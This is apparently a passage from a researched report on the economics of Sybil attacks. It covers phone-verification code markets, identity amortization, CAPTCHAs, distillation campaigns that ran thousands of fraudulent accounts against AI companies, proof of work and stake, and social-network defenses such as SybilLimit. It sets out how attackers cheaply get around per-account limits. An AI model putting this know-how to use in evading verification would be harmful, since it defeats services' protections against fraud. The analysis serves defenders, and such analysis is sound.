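A limit of one free account per network address shuts out 499 of 500 students who share their school's address, while someone with access to 500 addresses still gets 500 accounts. Services therefore tend to combine several looser limits, for example by asking for a phone number at registration and counting requests per address.

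### The market for phone codes

A service checks a phone number by texting it a code, which the applicant types in. Vendors use "farms" of thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes, then sell them. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues studied this market using their Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the vendors' prices daily.

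The researchers found seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses four of them at a time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, though COTSI's *Methodology* gives five. The index covered 546 platforms and 198 countries and regions at its launch in July 2024. Its averages give more weight to offers with more codes in stock, so they reflect what is for sale, which may differ from what people buy.

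Between July 2024 and July 2025, an SMS verification code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. By platform, the global average was 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

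In the earlier example of a service with 100 free requests a month, opening 99 extra accounts saved money at ten cents per account, about the average price of a code in the United Kingdom, but not at five dollars, about the average in Japan. The Japanese price doesn't protect a service that accepts foreign numbers, because an attacker will buy codes wherever they are cheapest. Roozenbeek gives the example of a Facebook account registered in Russia that posts about American elections without most readers noticing. But WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local needs a local number.

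This may also explain why account prices on those two apps rose before elections. The researchers compared prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found average increases of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but no such link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns were buying accounts. That fits the pattern, but the price data don't identify the buyers.

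A working account also requires more than a code. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and codes from another more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual numbers, which platforms can often recognize and block, while a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. If a vendor charges ten cents for every attempt, an account costs about 48 cents at the lower success rate and 11 cents at the higher one. A failed attempt may also get the buyer's network address banned. Even so, Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

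Laws can restrict the supply of verification codes. Russia banned the registration of accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of codes for Russian numbers. They continued to sell numbers from other countries, and some of these vendors operated from Russia. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, but the published average prices end too early to show whether the law raised them.

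### One number for several accounts

The price of a code overstates the identity cost if one phone number can verify several accounts. Maleki and colleagues call this identity amortization, because an attacker spreads the cost of a resource over many identities. Suppose a resource costs $K$ and supports up to $m$ identities, and each identity has a further cost $c$ that the attacker can't share. A designer who assumes that every identity needs its own resource will put the price at $K+c$. An attacker who uses each resource fully pays only

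$$\frac{K}{m}+c.$$

The designer's estimate is too high by a factor of at most $m$, and the factor is closest to $m$ when $c$ is small. An attacker who already owns a number with room for another account pays only $c$ to add one.

Maleki and colleagues used prices from *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, a 2014 study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues. At the time, a phone verification code for one account cost 14 cents, and a SIM card cost between 14 and 42 cents when bought in bulk. Thomas and colleagues found that 58% of abusive accounts belonged to groups of at least five that shared a phone number, so Maleki and colleagues assumed that one SIM card could verify five accounts. An email address and a solved puzzle together added 0.57 cents per account.

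An account with its own code cost 14.57 cents. When five accounts shared a 42-cent SIM card, each cost $0.42/5 + 0.0057$ dollars, or about 9 cents. When they shared a 14-cent card, each cost 3.4 cents. Assuming a separate code for every account overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. For 60 accounts, the estimate would be $8.74, but the attacker could pay $5.38 with the 42-cent cards or $2.02 with the 14-cent cards.

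Market prices at the time partly support this. The cheapest phone-verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, well below the 14.57 cents it cost to verify one separately. Sellers could have reached that price by sharing numbers between accounts, but they also used free internet phone numbers, which the calculation leaves out. Prices fell by 30–40% while sellers used these free numbers heavily, and recovered after Google penalized registrations from the numbers' providers.

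These prices are more than a decade old, and nobody has published a matching current set. When Maleki and colleagues replaced only the code prices with COTSI averages, the factor ranged from 1.2 to 4.3. The factor of 1.2 is for a British code at 10 cents and a SIM card at 42 cents. At those prices, sharing a card costs less than buying codes only if all five accounts use it.

If a service requires several credentials to register, an attacker can reuse each one for as many accounts as it allows. Suppose registration requires a phone number and a payment card. If a 42-cent SIM card works for five accounts and a $2 virtual card works for ten, each account costs about 28 cents. A designer who assumed that every account needed a new number and card would expect a cost of $2.42.

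### Who pays when verification gets stricter

A service might try to make phone verification more expensive, but an attacker may pay none of the extra cost. Maleki and colleagues compared several measures in a scenario where an attacker needs 60 accounts and buys SIM cards at 42 cents each, while an honest user buys one code for 14 cents.

| Change | Extra cost to the attacker (60 accounts) | Extra cost to an honest user (one account) |
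|---|---|---|
| A code costs 1 cent more | none | 1 cent |
| A SIM card costs 1 cent more | 12 cents | none |
| Every account costs 1 cent more in some way that can't be shared | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| At most four accounts per number | $1.26 | none |
| At most three accounts per number | $3.36 | none |

The attacker doesn't buy codes, so a higher code price hurts only the honest user. A limit of three accounts per phone number would instead hurt the attacker, who would need 20 SIM cards rather than 12 and pay $8.74, the same as buying 60 separate codes. The limit wouldn't affect an honest user with one account.

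Raising the cost that an attacker can't share also works, but it raises costs for honest users too. To cut the designer's overestimate to a factor of 1.2, the service would have to add about 19 cents to the cost of every account, which would make an honest account 2.3 times as expensive.

Most people already own a phone, so in practice they give up only a moment and some privacy to verify an account. The honest user in the calculation is more like someone who has no phone or doesn't want to hand over their number. The limit on sharing also stops a parent from registering four children with one phone.

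A service can limit sharing only on its own platform. Dek points out that one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, and that vendors recover its cost from the most popular ones and profit from the rest. If a vendor pays $5 for a card and uses it once on each of 200 platforms, the card costs 2.5 cents per account, even if every platform allows only one account per number. Maleki and colleagues model sharing within one system and leave sharing across services for future work.

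Relaxing a limit on sharing addresses makes attacks cheaper. In Maleki and colleagues' calculation for Tor, letting eight relays share an IP address instead of two cuts the cost of a large attack by more than half if an address costs over four times as much as running a relay. Tor raised the limit because addresses were scarce, but that scarcity also increases how much an attacker saves by sharing them.

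### What a CAPTCHA adds

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the traffic lights in a set of photographs. Each registration needs a new solution, so an attacker can't spread the cost of one solution across many accounts. But attackers can pay other people to solve the puzzles. In 2013–14, this cost 70 cents per thousand, or 0.07 cents each, which was half a percent of the price of a phone code. At that rate, the CAPTCHAs for 25,000 accounts would cost $17.50.

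AI can only lower the cost of solving CAPTCHAs, because an attacker will use it whenever it is cheaper than paid workers. Current models can interpret images and operate a web browser, which is what most CAPTCHAs test. Even a puzzle that no model could solve would add little to the price of an account. If a person earning $3.60 an hour solves it in ten seconds, the attacker pays one cent.

Honest users spend those ten seconds too, which adds up to about 2,800 hours for every million registrations. A CAPTCHA may still be worthwhile against simple scripts whose owners haven't connected them to a solver, but it adds almost nothing to the identity cost for anyone who wants thousands of accounts.

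### Thousands of accounts at AI companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its AI model, Claude, for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid this use of Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

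These companies used accounts in other names mainly because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, rather than to get free requests. They went through proxy services, which resell access from large collections of accounts. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

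Later campaigns were larger. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026, Reuters), Anthropic told two U.S. senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February, including the other three in the table. The last column gives the number of exchanges per account per day.

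| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 | more than 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot | ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Zhipu | ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 282 |

Most of these averages are no higher than what one busy person might send. The accounts in use on a given day must have sent more than the average, because Anthropic banned some accounts along the way and the work was probably uneven. On its busiest day, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. Still, a limit of 100 requests per account per day would not have been a great obstacle. Zhipu could have stayed within it by adding about 500 accounts. If each needed a phone code, at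 the average American price of 26 cents, the total cost of the codes would have been about $130.

By the same reasoning, codes for Alibaba's 25,000 accounts would have cost $6,500, or about 0.02 cents per exchange. To raise the total to $1 million, Anthropic would have to make every account cost $40, including those of honest customers.

Other American companies have faced similar campaigns. OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported that Chinese companies had also targeted OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. They added that the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. This is the reverse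 of a Sybil attack, since many people share one identity, but it also defeats a limit meant for one person.

Two of the practices Anthropic describes are not Sybil attacks in the usual sense, and a limit on new accounts has no effect on either. Proxy services often use access keys stolen from real customers, which is impersonation. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from outside vendors.

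The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. That should catch people who use a few accounts heavily, but it is less useful against an attacker who can afford enough accounts to keep usage low on each one. Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning them one at a time. This is difficult when the attacker has accounts in reserve. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group, parts of which had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

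Anthropic can also require the holder of a suspicious account to prove their identity, and bans those who don't. In terms of Maleki and colleagues' model, this raises the cost that an attacker can't share, but only for accounts that have attracted suspicion. Most honest customers therefore never face the check, though Anthropic will suspect some by mistake. An attacker can still hire nominees to pass the check, at whatever price they charge for lending their names.

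## Paying for influence with computation or stake

A system can give out influence in proportion to a resource that is costly to acquire, instead of charging for each account. Extra accounts then bring no advantage. Bitcoin uses computing power as this resource, and many newer blockchains use deposits of their own currency.

### Postage for email

The idea of paying with computation began as a remedy for junk mail. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that a sender's computer should do a moderately hard calculation for every message:

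1. The sender's computer hashes the message together with the time and the recipient's address.
2. It applies a "pricing function" to the hash, which might take ten seconds, and attaches the result.
3. The recipient's computer checks the result in perhaps a hundredth of a second. It discards the message if the result is wrong or the time is too far off.

Dwork and Naor required that nobody could save work by computing the function in bulk, so sending a million messages would take about a million times as much work as sending one. Since each message required its own computation, a spammer would gain nothing by writing under a thousand names. Recipients could exempt friends and mailing lists from the requirement.

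Adam Back, who didn't know of this proposal, announced a similar system called Hashcash in 1997. It used a hash puzzle of the kind Douceur later suggested for testing identities. In the example from Back (1997), *hash cash postage implementation*, the sender had to find a string whose hash matched a target in the first 17 bits. That takes about 131,000 attempts on average, but Back's computer happened to find one after 57,450, in about eight seconds. He predicted that a 20-bit puzzle would put spammers out of business overnight, and that people with little money could compete with millionaires "on equal terms". Five years later, Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, acknowledged that a busy server that required puzzles would divide its connections roughly in proportion to computing power, which favors people with fast processors.

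### Why postage did not stop spam

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the email puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and they assumed the spammer wanted another dollar in profit. Advertisers had once paid a tenth of a cent per message, so a computer could earn that $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day. Each puzzle had to take 43 seconds to limit the computer to 2,000 messages a day.

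The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 was about 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on a slow computer as on a fast one, which reduced the margin to a factor of about eight.

Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they hijacked a million, each could send at most 250 messages a day if spam were to stay at 1% of legitimate email, so the puzzle would have to take almost six minutes. Laurie and Clayton compared this limit with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Only 1.6% sent more than four times the daily average, but many switched on their computers just before sending their mail. A limit of 11 messages an hour, roughly 250 a day, would have obstructed 13% of the customers.

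Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable, according to CircleID. In a 2018 mailing-list discussion titled *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton objected to treating the hijacked machines as merely a way around the puzzle. He argued that proof of work doesn't separate good senders from bad ones. It measures computing power, and a spammer may have more of that than an honest user.

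### Bitcoin's lottery

Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle to decide who adds the next block. A miner gathers new transactions into a block, includes the hash of the previous block and an arbitrary number, and hashes the result. If the hash doesn't start with enough zero bits, the miner changes the number and tries again. The first miner to succeed sends the block to the others, who check it and start work on the next one. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep the average rate of new blocks steady.

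Every guess has the same chance of success, so a miner gains nothing by guessing under fifty names instead of one. Nakamoto called proof-of-work "essentially one-CPU-one-vote" and contrasted it with one vote per IP address, which anyone with many addresses could subvert. The phrase sounds more egalitarian than the rule is, since one person may own many processors.

When two versions of the ledger conflict, miners follow the one with more work behind it. An attacker who wants to take back a payment must therefore redo the block that contains it and overtake everyone else. If the attacker has a share $q$ of the computing power, less than half, and is $z$ blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

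$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^z.$$

Nakamoto also accounted for the blocks an attacker might find in secret while the recipient waits. Against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, waiting for five blocks brings the risk below 0.1%. Against 30% it takes 24 blocks, and against 45% it takes 340. An attacker with more than half will eventually catch up.

Bitcoin can use a puzzle that failed for email because Bitcoin can tolerate some dishonest miners. A spammer with 1% of the world's computing power could have sent an enormous amount of junk, but a dishonest miner with 1% gets only about 1% of the blocks. Honest miners need more total computing power than the attacker, but nobody has to identify them. Bitcoin also pays miners, and people can use it without mining. Under the email scheme, everyone who wrote to a stranger would have had to solve puzzles for no reward.

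### Raising the price during an attack

*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) classifies proof of work as a form of resource burning, the verifiable consumption of a resource. Other forms consume storage or, in the case of CAPTCHAs, human time. The main drawback is that honest participants have to keep consuming resources even when nobody is attacking. In May 2020, Bitcoin was using electricity at a rate of about 58 terawatt-hours a year, comparable to Bangladesh's consumption.

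The same three researchers designed a cheaper defense, called Ergo, for networks that only need to keep Sybil identities in the minority. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe two kinds of test:

- **Entry:** a newcomer solves a puzzle whose difficulty is one plus the number of identities that joined recently. "Recently" means within the time it normally takes for about one honest newcomer to arrive.
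- **Purge:** after arrivals and departures add up to one eleventh of the membership, all members solve an easy puzzle at the same time. The network drops those that fail.

Suppose a network has 10,000 members and one honest newcomer arrives every second. If an attacker adds 100 identities a second, the difficulty of joining rises by about 1 with each identity, from 1 to 100, so the attacker must do about 5,000 units of work per second. The honest newcomer does at most about 100. The attack also triggers a purge every nine seconds, which requires about 1,100 units of work per second, on average, from the honest members. Honest participants therefore do about 1,200 units per second in total, a quarter of the attacker's work.

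If the attacker adds 1,000 identities a second, the attacker's cost rises a hundredfold, to 500,000 units, but the honest members' cost rises only tenfold, to 12,000. With a fixed entry price, honest costs would grow in proportion to the attacker's. In general, if the attacker spends $T$ per second and $J$ honest identities join per second, honest spending under Ergo is

$$O\left(\sqrt{TJ}+J\right),$$

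which means that it is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets. So the honest side spends far less than the attacker in a large, sustained attack, but may spend more in a small one. With no attack at all, it still has to pay for ordinary arrivals and purges.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls at most one eighteenth of the network's computing power, or of whatever resource the puzzles use. Sybil identities then always make up less than a sixth of the membership. Honest members need closely synchronized clocks, because a purge is the kind of simultaneous test that Douceur thought impractical in large networks. A server, or a committee with an honest majority, has to set the puzzles. The constant grows steeply if honest arrivals come in bursts or their rate changes abruptly.

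In simulations based on how participants joined and left four networks, including Bitcoin and BitTorrent, Ergo reduced the computation required of honest participants by a factor of up to about 100 compared with earlier defenses. But Ergo assumes that an attacker has at most an eighteenth of the network's computing power, and an attacker could easily exceed that in a small network, especially by hijacking other people's machines.

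### Deposits in place of puzzles

Under proof of stake, participants called validators lock up some of the blockchain's own currency as a deposit. The protocol chooses one of them at random to add the next block, with a probability proportional to the deposit. Other validators then vote on the block, with votes weighted by deposit. In many such systems, a validator who provably breaks the rules, for instance by signing two conflicting blocks, loses part of the deposit, a penalty called slashing. Slashing supplies a deterrent that mining already has, since a miner who works on two versions of the ledger has to divide computing power between them, while a validator can sign both with almost no computation.

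Gupta and colleagues don't count proof of stake as resource burning, because the protocol measures stake without consuming it. They also expect proof of stake to remain mostly limited to cryptocurrencies, since everyone has to know how much stake each identity has.

Because the chance is proportional to the deposit, splitting a deposit gains nothing. This is less obvious in protocols that run a separate secret draw for each validator, so that several can win at once or none at all. In the version that Cardano uses, a holder with a share $\sigma$ of the stake wins with probability $1-(1-f)^\sigma$, where $f$ is a constant. If the holder splits the stake into shares $a$ and $b$, the probability that both lose is

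$$(1-f)^a(1-f)^b=(1-f)^{a+b},$$

the same as for the undivided stake.

Organizations that give one vote per token rely on the same principle when they decide how to spend money or change their rules. But voters usually don't have to put down a deposit that they would lose after a harmful decision. If voters can borrow tokens, a vote may cost much less than the token's price. At 10% interest a year, borrowing $1 million worth of tokens for one day costs about $274, and the borrower gets any collateral back.

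### Cardano's cap on stake pools

Most coin holders don't want to run a server around the clock. On Cardano, they can delegate their coins to a stake pool, whose operator runs the server and shares the rewards. *Pool splitting behaviour and equilibrium properties in Cardano rewards scheme* (University of Edinburgh, 2022) explains that without a limit, delegators might all choose the few pools with the best returns. Cardano therefore stops increasing a pool's rewards once the pool reaches a certain size and is "saturated". Because this cap applies to each pool, successful operators have a reason to open more pools.

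Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, tried to limit this by paying a bonus on coins that operators own and commit to their pool, called the pledge. If the designer wants $k$ pools, a pool is saturated when it holds $1/k$ of the stake. The reward of a saturated pool is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}+\alpha\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the pledge as a share of all stake, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The scheme has run on Cardano since July 2020, according to *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024). Lido Nation's *Optimal Pool Count* gives $k$ as 500, and Input Output's *v2 roadmap*, from the company that develops Cardano, gives $\alpha$ as 0.3.

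Suppose holders have staked a billion coins, so a pool is saturated at two million, and a saturated pool with no pledge earns 1,000 coins per period. Each 100,000 coins of pledge raise that by 15, to a maximum of 1,300 for a pool whose operator owns everything in it. An exchange that holds ten million of its customers' coins earns 1,000 if it puts them all in one pool, but 5,000 if it splits them evenly among five. The extra pools are worthwhile unless each costs more than 1,000 coins per period to run.

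The pledge is supposed to hold such operators back through competition for delegators. An operator with 100,000 coins of their own earns a total bonus of 15 coins whether they pledge them all to one saturated pool or 20,000 to each of five. But each of the five pools gets a bonus of only 3, so it has 12 fewer coins to share than a rival pool with 100,000 pledged. To match that rival with all five pools, the operator would have to pledge 500,000 coins. In the equilibrium that Brünjes and colleagues derive, an operator's own investment therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of pools they run.

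In this example, though, 12 coins are barely 1% of a pool's reward. An operator can make up the difference by running its servers slightly more cheaply, and an exchange can choose the pool for its customers. A larger bonus would matter more, but it would also increase the advantage of rich owners. Even at the current setting, a saturated pool that belongs entirely to its operator earns 30% more per coin than one with no pledge.

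The bonus for pledging seems to have had little effect. In April 2026, 83 operators with more than one pool controlled 76.7% of the stake in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly, according to Input Output's *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*. They ran 449 such pools. Of the 48 largest of these operators, 42 pledged nothing, which cost them about 550,000 ada (Cardano's currency) in bonuses every five days. Exchanges and companies that run pools for other institutions held 34.9% of the stake, and they can't pledge coins that belong to their customers.

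Input Output's *SPO incentives* reports that the number of operators with several pools has risen from 23 to 85 (a slightly different count), while the number of pools run by single-pool operators has fallen from 555 to 291. Cardano has well over 500 pools, as its designers wanted, but far fewer operators. Concentration may be higher than these figures suggest, since an operator who hides the connection between two pools counts as two operators.

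The minimum fee may also have helped large operators. Each pool must charge its delegators at least 170 ada per five-day period, which takes 17% of the rewards of a pool that earns 1,000 ada but only 1.7% if it earns 10,000, so delegators do better in large pools. An operator with ten pools also collects the fee ten times. CardanoCube's *DRep Votes* reports that Input Output's researchers once thought a high minimum fee discouraged splitting but now think it encourages it. It also describes a proposal to lower the fee to 75 ada.

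A more drastic proposal, which Henin (2026) evaluates, would reward a pool's stake only up to 100 times its operator's pledge, so a pool with no pledge would earn nothing. In the example, one saturated pool would need a pledge of 20,000 coins and five would need 100,000, so splitting would no longer get around this limit. The exchange would have to own coins worth 1% of its customers' deposits, but it could still run as many pools as it could afford to back.

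### Ethereum's million validators

Ethereum, another large proof-of-stake blockchain, used to cap each validator's stake at 32 ether, which was also the minimum deposit. Any ether above the cap earned no rewards and added no voting weight. A company with 32,000 ether therefore ran 1,000 validators, often on shared machines. By early 2025 the network had more than a million validators, but many of them belonged to the same operators. Each validator sent a vote every 6.4 minutes, which placed a growing load on the network.

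In May 2025, an upgrade called Pectra raised a validator's maximum balance to 2,048 ether and left the minimum at 32. The company can now combine its 1,000 validators into 16, with about the same voting weight and average reward as before. The upgrade also cut the initial slashing penalty from 1/32 of the balance to 1/4,096, because a single mistake by a validator with 2,048 ether would otherwise have cost at least 64 ether. Raising the cap gave large holders no new power, because they could already get around the old one by running more validators. A fall in the number of validators since then is therefore not evidence that Ethereum has become more centralized.

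### Wealth in place of equality

Many people object to proof of stake because it gives the most influence to those with the most money. Gupta and colleagues quote the researcher Dahlia Malkhi, who calls it "fundamentally vulnerable" for this reason. A similar objection applies to mining because computing power also costs money.

A proportional rule doesn't by itself increase the share of the system that the rich hold. If a holder with 100 coins and one with 10,000 both earn 5%, the second still has 100 times as much as the first. Brünjes and colleagues consider the common belief that proof of stake is inherently less equitable than proof of work unfounded. But in practice, running a server costs about the same for a small stake as for a large one, so small holders either earn less per coin or pay someone else to run one. A large operator can also spread the cost of staff and buildings over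 many machines, as Maleki and colleagues point out in their work on identity amortization.

Electing delegates with equal power doesn't solve the problem. On the blockchain EOS, token holders vote for 21 block producers, who all have the same power regardless of how many votes they receive. According to Brünjes and colleagues, at one point in 2018 producers representing only 2.2% of the stake could have halted the system.

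In *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (2019), Kwon and colleagues examine what it would take to spread power evenly. They define the Sybil cost as the extra amount one player pays to run several nodes, compared with the total that separate players would pay to run one each. If ten people can each run a node for $100, and one person can run ten for $1,000, the Sybil cost is zero. If that person has to pay $5,000, the Sybil cost is $4,000.

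With a suitable Sybil cost, a blockchain could reward small participants more generously without giving large ones a reason to split into several identities. But the only known way to impose such a cost is to have a trusted party check identities, and these systems are meant to avoid relying on one. As far as Kwon and colleagues knew, the Sybil cost was zero in every blockchain open to all. They conclude that without such a cost, power is very unlikely to become evenly distributed when participants start with very unequal resources.

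Older figures for the two largest blockchains also show considerable concentration. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the four largest mining pools routinely controlled more than half of Bitcoin's computing power, and reports that the staking service Lido controlled about 30% of all staked ether in 2023. These figures overstate how much any one owner controls, because a mining pool's members can take their machines elsewhere and Lido divides its validators among many companies. But a pool coordinates its members' work, so it can still have considerable influence until they leave.

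### What an attack costs

Defenders of these systems reply that an attacker still has to pay for influence, however unequally it is distributed. If honest validators have deposited $10 billion, an attacker must deposit $5 billion to hold a third of the total, no matter how many identities it creates.

An attacker who pays for influence may not lose all of the money. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* distinguishes resources that participants can reuse from those they have to buy again in every period. A miner has to keep buying electricity but can reuse the mining machine. A deposit can also be reused, and it earns rewards while it is staked. An attacker may therefore be able to hold a large stake for years at little cost, or even at a profit, before using it in an attack.

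The main deterrent is therefore the loss that follows an attack. Nakamoto argued that a miner with most of the computing power would earn more by following the rules than by undermining the system and the value of their own coins. Ethereum adds a penalty that takes a larger share of each offending validator's balance when more stake is involved. If validators with 1% of all stake commit a slashable offense at around the same time, each eventually loses about 3% of its balance. If validators with a third of all stake do so, they lose everything. Since the penalty depends on the total stake involved, an attacker can't reduce it by splitting the stake among more validators.

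This deterrent is weaker against someone who expects to gain more outside the system, for instance by betting on a fall in the currency's price. It may also fail against people who have already sold their coins. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) mentions long-range attacks, in which someone uses keys that held stake in the past to sign a false version of the ledger's history. When an exchange stakes its customers' coins, slashing takes the customers' money unless the exchange compensates them. Cardano doesn't slash stake, so a misbehaving operator with no pledge risks its future fees and reputation, but no deposit.

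## Trust networks and reputation as limits on fake identities

An attacker can buy computers, coins and phone verification codes, but a friendship requires another person's consent. Several defenses therefore evaluate an identity by its connections to people the system already trusts. Douceur showed that ordinary vouching fails once false identities can vouch for one another. These newer defenses instead look for the few links that join a group of false identities to everyone else.

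### Two groups and one attack edge

An attacker with a thousand Sybil identities can easily link them to each other in any pattern, but each link to an honest participant, called an attack edge, requires winning that participant's trust. If attack edges are scarce, a short random walk that starts at an honest participant will rarely cross one.

Suppose five honest people, A to E, are all friends with one another. An attacker runs five identities, V to Z, which are also all friends. The only attack edge joins E and V. A walk starts at A, whom the system trusts, and at each step moves to a randomly chosen friend. If $p_t(u)$ is the chance that the walk is at identity $u$ after $t$ steps, and $u$ has $d(u)$ friends, then

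$$p_{t+1}(v)=\sum_{u \text{ linked to } v}\frac{p_t(u)}{d(u)}.$$

| Identity | Friends | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 9.5% |
| B, C, D (each) | 4 | 25% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| E | 5 | 25% | 18.8% | 20.1% | 11.9% |
| V | 5 | 0% | 5% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| W, X, Y, Z (each) | 4 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 9.5% |
| All five Sybil identities | | 0% | 5% | 7.8% | 50% |

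A walk at E has a one-in-five chance of crossing to V on its next step. It has a 25% chance of being at E after one step and an 18.75% chance after two, so at most 8.75% of walks can have crossed by the third step. This limit would be the same with five million identities behind V. But after many steps, a walk's chance of being at an identity no longer depends on where the walk started, only on how many friends that identity has. The walk must therefore be long enough to reach all the honest people but short enough that it seldom crosses.

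Having only one attack edge also matters. If each of the five honest people had accepted a Sybil identity as a friend, 49% of walks would have crossed within three steps.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses this bottleneck in a protocol that needs no central operator. Each participant fixes a random rule that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so two routes that arrive by the same link leave by the same link and stay together from then on. Each of the $n$ honest participants sends out a route of roughly $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps and registers a public key along it. A participant accepts a newcomer if their routes cross and the newcomer's key is registered at the crossing.

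Two honest routes of that length will probably cross, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. A Sybil identity's route can reach the honest side only through an attack edge, and all routes through the same attack edge merge into one path. These routes differ only in how many steps they have left, and each can register one key. Each attack edge therefore admits at most as many Sybil identities as a route has steps, which is $O(\sqrt{n}\log n)$.

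SybilLimit, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaces the single long route with many short ones of about $\log n$ steps and compares the last link of each. This reduces the number of fake identities accepted to $O(\log n)$ per attack edge. The table gives their results for a simulated network of a million honest participants.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil identities accepted per attack edge | about 2,000 | about 10 |
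| Attack edges beyond which the guarantee fails | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for Sybil identities to outnumber honest ones | 500 | nearly 100,000 |

Neither protocol can reduce the number of accepted fake identities to zero. An attacker who makes one real friend and runs one identity looks like any other person with one friend, and adding a few more identities barely changes the shape of the network. Yu and colleagues prove that any defense based only on how quickly random walks spread must accept at least some constant number of fake identities per attack edge.

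Both guarantees assume that attack edges are few compared with the number of honest people. They also assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", which means that after a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, a random walk's position barely depends on where it started. If there are $g$ attack edges, a walk of $w$ steps from a random honest participant has at most a $gw/n$ chance of crossing one. With a million participants, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, that chance is at most 2%.

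### Do real friendships mix quickly?

Yu and colleagues tested three real networks with up to nearly a million members, including the social site Friendster and a database of scientific coauthors. They found that random walks on these networks mixed within 10 to 20 steps. Other researchers measured some of the same networks and concluded that the walks mixed much more slowly.

Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* traces much of the disagreement to people with few friends, whom the favorable tests had removed. In a sparse network, removing everyone with fewer than five friends can eliminate more than half the members. Yu defends this by arguing that a real system could ask newcomers to find five friends. Until they did, they could use the service by adopting a trusted member's judgments, but others wouldn't count their votes. This makes the guarantee more credible but puts honest newcomers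 at a disadvantage.

Slow mixing usually means the network is split into separate communities, and an honest community with few outside links looks much like a cluster of Sybil identities. Viswanath and colleagues found that general-purpose community-detection algorithms did about as well as SybilLimit on several networks. They also showed that an attacker who concentrates attack edges around one honest participant can badly mislead that participant.

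Yu argued that no attacker can surround everybody, so most participants remain safe if each makes their own judgments. This is a good answer for SybilLimit, but it is less useful to a company that picks a few trusted accounts and applies one verdict to everyone, because an attacker can then target those accounts.

### Tests on social networks, 2010–2011

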